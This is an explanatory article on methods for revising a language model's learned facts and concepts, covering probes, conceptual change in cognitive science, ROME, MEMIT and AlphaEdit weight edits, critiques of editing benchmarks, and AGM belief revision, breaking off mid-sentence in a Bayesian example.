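# Methods for revising an AI system's learned concepts and world model

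## What is there to revise in a trained model?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and afterwards it can name the capital of France, explain why ice floats and classify whales as mammals. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the program, and any facts and concepts the model has lie somewhere in those numbers. Some of what it learns is false, some goes out of date, and some, such as how to make a nerve agent, is information its developers would rather it did not have. This information isn't stored as lines in a file that developers could correct, so since about 2020 researchers have worked on methods for changing a model after training. It is unclear how far the effects of these methods extend, because a model may give a new answer while the concepts in that answer, and the links between them, stay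 the same.

### Weights, activations and directions

A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay fixed while the model runs. Activations are the numbers the weights produce from a particular prompt, and they last only for that run. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) follows the prompt "New Orleans is in" through a model. The program splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into an embedding, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a chain of layers. In each layer, an attention mechanism moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector for "Orleans" picks up something from "New", and a small neural network then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's vector to compute a probability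 for every possible next token. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability. Pre-training repeats this process on real passages, each time adjusting the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller dataset, often one that includes people's ratings of the model's answers.

A layer adds to the vector it receives and leaves the old contents in place:

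new vector = old vector + attention output + small network's output

Engineers call this running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads the sum and adds its output to it, so a late layer can use what an early layer added. Everything the model has computed about a token must therefore share the same few thousand coordinates.

Because of this sharing, nobody can simply look up where a model stores "planet". A neuron is one unit in one of the small networks and has one activation. A few neurons respond to a single recognisable thing, but more often a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed mixture of many neurons' activations, and each neuron contributes to many such mixtures. Researchers call this distributed representation. Suppose a model has only two neurons, and "planet" is the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "metal" is the direction (0.8, −0.6). A concept's score, which measures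 how strongly it is present, is found by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. If the activations are (3, 4), planet scores 0.6×3 + 0.8×4 = 5 and metal scores 0.8×3 − 0.6×4 = 0. Switching off the first neuron lowers planet to 3.2, but it also moves metal from 0 to −2.4, even though metal had nothing to do with the prompt. Real models seem to represent far more concepts than they have coordinates, so the directions cannot all be at right angles, and even a change made exactly along one direction slightly affects others. Some concepts also need more than one direction. The days of the week, for example, repeat in a cycle, so a circle represents them better than a line.

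Researchers look for such directions by training linear probes. A probe is a simple, separate classifier that receives only the model's activations. It multiplies them by its own weights, adds up the results and answers yes or no. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model with only two dimensions, in which the activations for true sentences gather on one side of a plot and those for false sentences on the other. A probe that separates the two groups may have found a direction for truth, or for some other property that the true sentences in the sample happened to share. Either would produce a high score on the sample. A probe also shows only that information is present, not whether the model uses it.

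### Beliefs, concepts and world models

Here, a belief is a claim that a model treats as true, as judged by its answers, reasoning and internal states. The word implies nothing about consciousness.

Beliefs are made up of concepts. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey (2000), in *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, describes concepts as units of mental representation about the size of a single word, such as "animal", "heat" or "alive". They support inferences (if aardvarks are mammals, aardvarks bear live young) and refer to things in the world. She distinguishes a concept's core properties, which explain its other properties, from its peripheral ones. Similarly, a concept in a model is a category or property that the model represents, together with its members, defining features and links to other concepts.

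A world model is the internal structure a system uses to predict the state of the world and how it changes. In some game-playing agents, it is a separate component that takes a position and an action and returns the next position. In a language model, researchers have to infer it. For example, they have used probes to recover the state of an Othello board from the activations of a network trained on the game's moves. Beliefs about particular things are part of this structure, and a developer who changes one belief may or may not change the parts related to it.

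### A new fact, a new definition, a new structure

Pluto has five known moons. If astronomers found a sixth, a model that learned of it would have to update the count and perhaps learn the new moon's name, but the meanings of "moon" and "Pluto" would not change.

In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition, so it left the category, and the number of planets went from nine to eight. The union had changed the test for membership without any new discovery about Pluto that day. The new test also applies to future cases, so a newly found large round body in a crowded orbit would be called a dwarf planet. A model that has only learned the sentence "Pluto is not a planet" could still count nine planets or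 misclassify the next such body.

Carey describes a similar shift in children. Preschoolers think of a baby as essentially a small, helpless animal. Later they understand it as an animal's offspring, and see its smallness and helplessness as consequences of that. An earlier paper, *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* (Carey, 1988), describes a four-year-old who agreed that dogs have baby dogs but decided, after long thought, that worms have only "short worms". The boy was reasoning quite well from his own concept of a baby, though an adult would hear a mistake about worms.

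Heat and temperature are the standard example of restructuring, a change in which concepts exist or in how they connect. In modern physics the two are different kinds of quantity. Two equal cups of water together hold twice the heat of one, but combining them doesn't add their temperatures. Carey points out that a cup at 80°F poured into a cup at 100°F gives water at 90°F, not 180°F. She and Marianne Wiser studied the writings of a seventeenth-century academy in Florence whose members, the self-styled Experimenters, were the first to investigate thermal phenomena systematically. The Experimenters used a single variable, "degree of heat", which sometimes meant temperature and sometimes the amount of heat. They never measured the two separately or asked how one depends on the other. After the chemist Joseph Black distinguished heat from temperature in the eighteenth century, no theory used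 the fused concept.

Carey rules out two other states of mind that could have produced much the same texts. The Experimenters might have had only one of the modern concepts, or they might have had both and wrongly believed that heat and temperature always rise together. In the second case, they would only have needed to learn that the same amount of heat warms a pound of mercury more than a pound of water. Someone with the fused concept could not make clear sense of that correction, because "degree of heat" would have to mean both the heat added and the resulting temperature. We can tell these cases apart only by examining the role a concept plays in the surrounding theory. Learning a finer distinction does not by itself amount to this kind of conceptual change, since a two-year-old who cannot tell collies from poodles may still use "dog" much as adults do.

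Carey adopts the idea of local incommensurability from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. People learn some sets of terms together, each partly through the others, and two such sets can divide up the same phenomena in incompatible ways. A modern chemist can work out whether an eighteenth-century author meant oxygen or oxygen-enriched air by "dephlogisticated air" in a given passage, but replacing the term with the matching modern one each time leaves sentences that no longer form a coherent text.

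The philosopher Paul Thagard expanded the distinction into a scale of changes, which Bozdag and De Benedetto (2022) set out with examples in *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge*. The two lowest levels are adding an instance ("that blob in the distance is a whale") and adding a rule ("whales eat sardines"). The next levels are adding new parts, new kinds and new concepts, then collapsing an old distinction, then moving a branch to another place in the hierarchy, as Darwin did when he put humans among the animals. The highest level is changing the principle of the whole classification, as Darwin did when he sorted organisms by descent instead of form. Thagard claimed that formal theories of belief revision, which add and withdraw single sentences, can capture only the two lowest levels. Bozdag and De Benedetto answer with a formal system that captures every level but the highest, but it works by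 revising whole conceptual structures, so they concede much of his point. The planet decision spans several levels, because it removes one instance, adds the concept of a dwarf planet and alters a criterion. Thagard's argument does not apply directly to neural networks, because training alters weights rather than a list of sentences, but it does give a reason to doubt that inserting claims one at a time will reorganise a model's concepts.

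The boundaries here are not sharp, and Carey herself assumes a continuum. diSessa and Sherin (1998), in *What changes in conceptual change?*, complain that much of the research never makes clear what counts as a concept. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, maintains that "temperature" kept its identity and meaning through two quite radical changes in the surrounding theory, which suggests that historians can disagree about whether a concept is new or an old one better understood. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1983), in a letter to Carey about the Florentine work, wrote that all concepts outside mathematics are somewhat confused. Intelligent programs would therefore have to use confused concepts, and amend them when they discovered the confusion or were told about it. He was interested in how far one can get with a confused concept before it causes a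 noticeable problem. This is a concern for anyone testing a model, since a model could answer many questions about heat correctly without distinguishing heat from temperature.

### Do language models have beliefs at all?

Revising a model's beliefs assumes that it has some. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, defend this assumption with an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett about raccoons. One can call a raccoon's internal state a "registration" or a "data structure", but anyone who uses it to predict the animal's behaviour will still use the logic of belief, so one might as well call it a belief. They add that stricter definitions tend to exclude many beliefs that people hold. A model can meet their own criteria to different degrees, and the criterion they test most is consistency. A model that accepts "a viper is a vertebrate" should also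 accept "vipers are vertebrates" and "a viper has a brain", but its answer on whether vipers are venomous should not depend on the first claim. Models with about 100 million weights did poorly. Their answers agreed across paraphrases less than 70 percent of the time, and their results on logical implications were mixed.

Those models are tiny by current standards. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested much more capable ones with a stricter method. They used 500 cases from each of three areas (screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments) and asked every model 16 questions about each case. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. From some of a model's answers they inferred a single number between 0 and 1 for each case, the model's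 supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. For weaker models they were much worse. Inferring two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. This is good evidence that belief is a useful notion for the most capable models. However, the study tested judgements about cases described in the prompt, whereas a developer who edits a model wants to change claims stored in the weights.

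*AI and World Models* (2026) states flatly that there are no beliefs inside a language model, and attributes the contrary impression to the human habit of reading a mind into anything that converses. That habit is real and explains why people attribute beliefs to models, but it doesn't settle whether the attributions predict anything. Murray Shanahan's better-known objection is that a bare language model only predicts sequences, so it does not really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained for with how it does the task. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth about many things.

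*Are language models rational?* (2024) raises a more careful doubt. Even if a model's internal states represent the world, not every representation is a belief, and beliefs have their own standard of correctness. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) explain why this matters for revision. A model trained on the writing of millions of people might simulate many authors with different beliefs, which would make it unclear whose belief an edit changes. Or it might be more like a database, with no aim of its own to be consistent. Training on human ratings pushes models towards truthful and consistent answers, but nobody knows how far. They also point out that predicting the next token of a fixed body of text gives a model little chance to learn how to revise beliefs, so a few more steps of the same training may not produce anything like rational revision.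 The strength of a belief is also hard to locate, because a model can express 80 percent confidence either by giving an answer a probability of 0.8 or by writing "I am 80 percent sure", and an edit to one may not change the other.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief. For interpretationists such as Dennett and Donald Davidson, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains, having beliefs means behaving in ways that are rational in light of them. Representationalists require an internal structure that stands for the claim. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, side with the interpretationists but find it harder to determine what a model believes than what an animal believes, because a change of prompt can alter what the model treats as true or make it play a role. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to examine the model's internals,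 which are fully accessible. They ask whether a candidate representation is accurate, coherent, uniform across topics and used in producing the output, and they treat all of these as matters of degree.

Engineers can evaluate an edit without deciding whether the model really has beliefs. They can measure whether the edited model gives the new answer when the question is reworded, draws the consequences, maintains the claim in another role, and shows the change in its activations. A sceptic can read the results as facts about dispositions and vectors. The sceptic's doubts also suggest tests. For example, if the model simulates different authors, an edit to one should fail when the prompt calls up another. It is harder to explain why an edit failed. As Hase and colleagues note, incoherence after an edit may come from the method, the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or its imitation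 of inconsistent authors. Testing the model before the edit helps, because the edit can't have caused incoherence that was already there.

### The main kinds of method

Fine-tuning trains a model a little further on new examples, updating either the whole model or a small set of added weights. Synthetic document finetuning does this with many generated texts, such as news stories and textbook pages, that are all written as if a chosen claim were true. Unlearning trains or edits a model to remove knowledge or an ability. Interventions on activations change the vectors while the model runs but not the weights, so their effect ends when the intervention does. Model editing computes a change to particular weights that is meant to alter one or a few facts and leave everything else the same.

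## How does a direct weight edit rewrite a fact?

Suppose a developer wants to edit a model so that it places the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, in Paris. Researchers like to test edits with false facts because the model can't have learned them already. The developer has to find weights that contribute to the answer "Seattle" and compute new values for them that produce "Paris", without changing the model's answers about other buildings. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method for doing this, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), along with a theory of where a transformer stores facts. Many later editing methods are variations on ROME.

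### The MLP as a store of keys and values

Most language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer contains a small neural network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) or feed-forward layer. The MLP has two weight matrices. The first turns a token's vector into a longer one, typically by a factor of four, and a simple non-linear function then suppresses many of the longer vector's entries. The second matrix, W, turns the long vector back into one of the original length, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream.

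*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) pointed out that this arrangement is almost identical to a key-value memory, which returns a stored value when it receives a matching key. In this view, each neuron in the long vector is a separate memory. Its incoming weights detect a pattern in the text, and its outgoing weights favour the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. Meng and colleagues instead treat the whole vector as a key. The long vector for "Space Needle" is a key k, and the output Wk is a value v that carries the tower's attributes, including its location. One matrix W can store many such pairs, all sharing the same numbers, as long as Wk is close to the right v for each k.

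### Choosing a layer by causal tracing

GPT-2 XL, the model in most of these experiments, has 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. To decide which layer to edit, Meng and colleagues used a procedure they named causal tracing, which runs each prompt three times. In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which hides most of the information about which building the prompt refers to. In the last run, they keep the noise but restore one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the model finish the run. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, the restored activation must have carried the missing information.

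They traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0 percent in the clean run and 8.5 percent with noise. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of the roughly 18.6 points lost. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token, across ten consecutive layers at a time, recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up a subject's attributes once the model has processed its full name, and that attention later copies these attributes to the end of the prompt. The decisive token was not always the last one in the name; for the maker of "Windows Media Player", it was "Windows".

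### The ROME update

ROME changes the second matrix, W, in one middle-layer MLP. It needs a key k* for the subject and a value v* for the new fact.

To compute the key, the program feeds the model about 50 short random texts that each end in "Space Needle" and averages the long vectors at the last token. To find the value, it uses gradient descent to search for a vector that, when substituted for the MLP's output at that token, makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris". The search also penalises any change in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", to preserve what the ROME paper calls the subject's essence. ROME is thus designed to alter one attribute and keep the subject in its old category.

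What remains is to find a new matrix W' that returns v* for k* and disturbs the other pairs as little as possible. Put the stored keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and their values in V. Assume that training has already made W the best fit to these pairs, the matrix for which the total squared error ‖WK − V‖² is smallest. ROME then solves

minimise ‖W'K − V‖² subject to W'k* = v*

Because W was the best fit, this is the same as changing the outputs for the stored keys as little as possible. Write C for KKᵀ, a square matrix that records how heavily the stored keys use each direction. Calculus gives a condition for the old best fit, and the same condition with an extra term for the constrained one, where L is an unknown vector (a Lagrange multiplier) that enforces the constraint:

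WC = VKᵀ

W'C = VKᵀ + Lk*ᵀ

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves (W' − W)C = Lk*ᵀ. C is symmetric, so multiplying by its inverse gives

W' = W + L(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

To find L, apply both sides to k* and use the requirement that W'k* = v*:

L = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator is the gap between the value the developer wants and the value W now returns. The denominator is a single number, so the change to W is one column vector times one row vector, or a rank-one matrix. Nobody has a list of the keys a model stores, so the program estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

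### The update with numbers

A toy memory with two-number keys shows what the formula protects. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and read a value of (1,0) as "in Seattle" and (0,1) as "in Paris". The Space Needle has the key (1,0), and a firm with offices in both cities has the key (1,1). The Eiffel Tower has the key (0,1), but it happens to be missing from the sample of stored keys. With the two sampled keys:

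C = [[2,1],[1,1]] and C⁻¹ = [[1,−1],[−1,2]]

To move the Space Needle to Paris, set k* = (1,0) and v* = (0,1). Then C⁻¹k* = (1,−1), and its product with k* is 1. The gap v* − Wk* is (−1,1), so L = (−1,1). The change to W is [[−1,1],[1,−1]], and

W' = [[0,1],[1,0]]

| Key | Subject | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | Space Needle | (1,0), Seattle | (0,1), Paris |
| (1,1) | Firm with two offices | (1,1), both | (1,1), both |
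| (0,1) | Eiffel Tower (not sampled) | (0,1), Paris | (1,0), Seattle |

The edit succeeds and leaves the facts about the firm unchanged, but it also changes the Eiffel Tower's stored location to Seattle. A cruder update that ignored C and changed W only along k* would have kept the Eiffel Tower in Paris but removed the firm's Seattle office, since the key (1,1) would return (0,2). Using C therefore shifts the side effects from keys that resemble the sample to keys that don't. Real keys have thousands of entries, and there are far more keys than entries, so a real update cannot preserve the output for every sampled key exactly and instead spreads a small error over them. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) examines the damage that edits do to representations.

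### The standard scores

Researchers grade an edit mainly on efficacy, generalization and locality. Efficacy, which some papers call reliability, is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used in the edit. Generalization is how often it does so for paraphrases of that prompt. Locality, or specificity, is the share of other facts that the edit leaves unchanged.

Meng and colleagues built a test set for these scores, CounterFact, with 21,919 false statements. Its locality prompts are chosen to be close to the edit. If the edit moves Paris out of France, a locality prompt may ask about Marseille. An older set, zsRE, checks one randomly chosen unrelated fact, which they found too insensitive to reveal damage. On CounterFact, ROME scored 100 percent for efficacy in GPT-2 XL, 96.4 for generalization and 75.4 for locality, compared with 78.1 for locality in the unedited model.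 Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100 percent efficacy, but its locality fell to 40.4. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the edited model generated text saying that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine. This text goes well beyond repeating the inserted word, although the vaccine claim is made up.

The 2022 paper "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" presents ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge and says it is unsuited to large-scale use. The paper also notes that edits work in only one direction. If an edit teaches a model that the iconic landmark in Seattle is a different building, the model needs a separate edit before it will describe that building as Seattle's iconic landmark.

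CounterFact's efficacy score is lenient because it counts an edit as successful when the new answer is more probable than the old one. An edit from "Seattle" to "Paris" succeeds if "Paris" has a probability of 3 percent and "Seattle" 2 percent, even if the model would write something else. On paraphrases, ROME succeeded 96.4 percent of the time, and the new answer led the old by an average of 62.7 percentage points. MEND, another editing method, succeeded on 65.4 percent of paraphrases, with an average lead of only 12.2 points.

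### Many edits at once

Running ROME again for every new fact works badly. After 10,000 such edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, only 21.0 percent of the new zsRE facts came out right, according to Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Their own method, MEMIT, makes all the edits in one calculation. It drops the rule that the new pair must fit exactly and puts old and new pairs into a single least-squares problem. With the new keys as columns of K₁, and the gaps between wanted and current values as columns of R, the change to W is

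Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is C multiplied by a number that sets how much weight the old pairs get. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective. ROME treats the new fact as an exact constraint, while MEMIT balances it against the old pairs. In the toy memory, with C₀ equal to C, the MEMIT formula returns (½,½) for the Space Needle, halfway between Seattle and Paris.

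MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first calculates the total change needed at the last of these layers. The first layer supplies a sixth of that change, the next a fifth of what is left, and so on. MEMIT recalculates the activations after each step because editing a layer changes the input to the layers above it. After 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer for 96.7 percent of the edited facts, and for 89.7 percent when the prompts were paraphrased. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6 percent, compared with 27.0 percent before the edits.

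In use, corrections arrive over time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied edits to the same model one after another. With both ROME and MEMIT, the model gradually lost earlier edits and other facts, then failed abruptly. The gradual phase lasted much longer with MEMIT.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, addressed this by restricting the directions in which an edit may act. If K₀ holds the keys to preserve, any change Δ for which ΔK₀ = 0 leaves their values exactly as they were. The changes with this property make up what the authors call the null space of K₀. To find it, the program collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, computes K₀K₀ᵀ and splits it into perpendicular directions, each with a number (its eigenvalue) for how much the keys use it. It discards the heavily used directions and builds from the rest a projection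 matrix P, which removes the forbidden part of any update. Then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

In the toy memory, the two sampled keys span both available directions, leaving no direction for an edit, so AlphaEdit could not change anything. If only the firm's key (1,1) needs protection, the ROME change [[−1,1],[1,−1]] is already allowed, because it sends (1,1) to zero. In a real model, few directions have an eigenvalue of exactly zero, so AlphaEdit also edits along those with eigenvalues below 0.01. This makes the guarantee approximate, and it covers only the sampled facts.

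The full formula differs little from MEMIT's. Here K_p holds the keys of earlier edits and I is the identity matrix:

MEMIT: Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K_pK_pᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

AlphaEdit: Δ = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in sequence to Llama 3 (8 billion weights). AlphaEdit reached 98.9 percent efficacy and 94.2 percent generalization, compared with 65.7 and 64.7 percent for MEMIT. Locality fell from 89.5 percent before editing to 67.9 percent with AlphaEdit, so the projection did not fully protect neighbouring facts. AlphaEdit had a smaller advantage in efficacy on the older GPT-J, where MEMIT still reached 98.6 percent after the same number of edits. AlphaEdit remains a standard point of comparison, and *AnyEdit++* (2026) calls it a key state-of-the-art method.

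### Editors that learn the update or store it elsewhere

Some editors replace the formula with a hypernetwork, a second network trained to predict weight changes. KE (Knowledge Editor) predicts them from the new statement, and MEND predicts them from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning on the statement would use. Hypernetworks handled large batches poorly. In Meng and colleagues' test with 10,000 zsRE edits, MEND got 19.4 percent of the new answers right.

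External-memory editors do not change the model's original weights. SERAC sends questions about rewritten facts through a separate set of parameters, and GRACE and WISE attach memory modules to the model. Keeping the original weights protects unrelated facts but also preserves the old fact, so an external memory can change an answer without revising anything the model had learned.

### Tracing does not show where to edit

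Causal tracing guided the choice of layers in ROME and MEMIT, and the success of both methods seemed to support the theory behind tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this connection fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* For each of 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly, they measured how strongly tracing located the fact in each of several layers, then used ROME to edit it at those layers. If the theory can guide editing, an edit should work best where tracing locates the fact.

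Tracing results did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing and success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent. ROME's average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last. Further tests covered other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and other editing methods, namely MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. Tracing never explained more than 3.2 percent of the variation beyond what the layer explained.

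Hase and colleagues see some value in tracing. It identified the subject's last token, which is still the best place to edit, and it may well show where information travels as the model runs. But which layer to edit is a separate question. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit to one can override what the others contribute. If so, a high efficacy score is not evidence that the old fact is gone. Meng and colleagues had already guessed that any middle layer could hold any fact, so Hase and colleagues' finding weakens the case for choosing a layer by tracing more than it weakens the key-value view. Some later work skips tracing; *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, ran ROME at a software library's default layer.

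### Letting the model write its own answer

Most editing papers tested models under conditions that don't occur in real use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three ordinary question-answering tests, and used editors to correct a model's wrong answers. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model. Editors succeed about 96 percent of the time under the scoring usual in editing papers, but six editors averaged 38.5 percent on Llama 2 (7 billion weights) under standard question-answering scoring.

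Scores varied widely around the average. Constrained fine-tuning scored 61.1 percent and ROME 58.5, while WISE scored 21.6 and GRACE 1.2. The new questions account for little of the fall, since editors that had scored near 100 percent on CounterFact also scored lower there once the researchers changed the scoring. ROME still did fairly well on CounterFact, at 84 to 88 percent depending on the model.

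Much of the loss came from a practice called teacher forcing. If the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", for example, the tester supplies "Wilhelm Conrad" and checks only whether the model would put "Röntgen" next, even if the model on its own would have begun with another name. The tester also stops at the length of the right answer, so nothing the model would add after that counts against it.

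To separate the causes, Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 on 3,000 questions, changing one condition at a time. ROME scored 98.5 percent at first, 93.0 with a task instruction before the question, and 85.1 when the model had to continue from its own words. Having another language model judge the answers, instead of counting matching tokens, lowered the score to 78.3. Letting Llama 3 write until it stopped by itself lowered it to 55.6. GRACE dropped from 99.8 to 41.2 with the instruction and ended at zero.

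The last step reduced ROME's measured performance the most. Edited models often gave the right answer but then kept going, repeating it or adding something false. One answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Part of the drop therefore comes from failing to stop rather than failing to learn the fact, though a user would still receive the wrong text.

Sequential editing was far worse. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, all the editors except constrained fine-tuning averaged 9.3 percent. Constrained fine-tuning averaged 40.5 percent but severely damaged unrelated facts. GRACE kept unrelated facts intact but learned almost none of the new ones. MEMIT did best when it made all its edits in one batch, but no editor passed 30 percent in the batch experiments with 1,000 edits. The six editors tested did not include AlphaEdit.

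### Asking about the negation

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes AlphaEdit and eight related editors in a simpler test. In one example, the researchers edit the model to give English as the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a native French speaker. They then prompt it with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". After this edit, many completions would be acceptable, but "English" would be wrong. They also did the reverse, editing with "is not English" and prompting with "is". They made 2,000 edits for each of four datasets, in batches of 100, and counted only exact matches. The table gives the share of AlphaEdit's answers that repeated the target word, in Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

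| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 83.0 |
| zsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 73.2 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 36.2 |

Only the values in the first column should be high. On three datasets, adding "not" to the edit or the question made far less difference than it should have. Liu and colleagues infer that the editing methods create a shortcut from "Darrieux" to "English" that bypasses the meaning of the sentence, much as adversarial attacks on image classifiers exploit meaningless patterns.

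The design of these editors makes such a shortcut easy to create. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at "Darrieux" are identical whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The edit adds the same value at that token in both cases, so only later layers can account for "not", and they sometimes do. On Wiki-CounterFact, the edited Llama models gave the target word for only 4 to 8 percent of negated questions, so Liu and colleagues' claim that all nine editors collapse on all four datasets is too strong. A fair assessment also depends on how well the unedited model handles negated prompts, since a model that ignores "not" before an edit will probably ignore it afterwards.

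In their other test, which is harder to explain away, they showed the edited model the full statement and asked whether it was true or false. On CounterFact, Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) edited with MEMIT produced the new answer 93.4 percent of the time but judged the matching statement correctly in only 37.3 percent of cases. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 86.0 and 31.2 percent. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so unless many replies were unusable, the edited models mostly labeled false the statements they had just learned to complete, whereas a belief should hold regardless of how the question is asked.

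### How editing researchers have replied

Much of the response has been new tests and new editors. *EtCon* (2025) uses a harder version of Yang and colleagues' protocol, in which the edited model must reason step by step before it answers. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats answers that the model generates without help as a core measure, on the grounds that a single wrong token can divert everything after it. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) questions locality scores as well.

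*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) accepts the criticism of teacher forcing but questions the stricter tests meant to replace it. Answers in most editing datasets have fewer than five tokens, while these tests often let a model generate up to 512. An editing method that taught the model a two-word answer can therefore fail because of text the model wrote much later. This is a reasonable objection to how the 38.5 percent figure is interpreted, but it does not apply to the true-or-false results.

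Long answers also reveal faults that don't appear in short ones. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) uses the term "epistemic dissonance" for cases in which an edited model states the new fact, then explicitly denies it and never returns to it. A test that checked only the first few words would mark such an answer correct. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* adds that even a complete answer, because it is only text, cannot show whether the new fact has replaced the conflicting one inside the model. Under the override that Hase and colleagues propose, both facts would remain in the model, and the prompt would determine which one it expresses.

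## Do the consequences of an edited fact change with it?

A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also stop placing it in Washington State, and should predict that its gift shop takes euros. The formulas used by ROME and its successors include the new fact and a sample of facts to protect, but not the new fact's consequences. Before testing whether those consequences change anyway, we need a standard for which ones should change.

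### What logic requires

One standard comes from AGM theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. The theory represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set, which is a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it. Suppose an agent starts with three sentences:

1. The Space Needle is in Seattle.
2. Everything in Seattle is in Washington State.
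3. Ice floats on water.

Its belief set then also contains "The Space Needle is in Washington State". *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, describes three operations on such a set. Expansion adds a sentence without checking for contradictions. Contraction removes a sentence, which may mean removing others that imply it. Revision keeps the set consistent by first contracting whatever contradicts the new sentence and then expanding the set to include it.

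Now the agent learns that the Space Needle is not in Washington State. It has to give up sentence 1 or sentence 2, and logic alone doesn't decide which. AGM theory constrains the outcome with rules called postulates:

- Success: the agent believes the new sentence.
- Consistency: the revised beliefs do not contradict each other, unless the new sentence contradicts itself.
- Inclusion: the agent believes nothing beyond what follows from its old beliefs and the new sentence together.
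- Preservation: if the new sentence conflicts with nothing, the agent keeps all its old beliefs.

Another postulate requires two sentences with the same meaning to produce the same revision, as Camargo (2026) explains in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*.

The postulates are based on minimal change, the idea that an agent should give up no more than the new information requires. It should therefore go on believing that ice floats, but the postulates don't guarantee this. Full-meet revision, one of the strategies covered in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025), satisfies every postulate. Yet it responds to any conflict by keeping only the new sentence and its consequences, so the agent no longer believes that ice floats. Theorists therefore add a ranking of which beliefs to give up first, for example those that explain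 least, but they have not agreed on one.

AGM theory also holds the language fixed. An agent can drop "Pluto is a planet", but it can't acquire the concept of a dwarf planet if its language can't express it. A model could therefore satisfy all the postulates without changing its concepts.

### What probability requires

In AGM theory an agent either believes a sentence or doesn't. Bayesian theories give each belief a probability. Let A be "Green studied architecture" and B be "Green is an architect", and suppose a model starts with P(A) = 0.1. It gives B a probability of 0.9 if A is true and 0.2 if A is false. Its overall probability for B should then be

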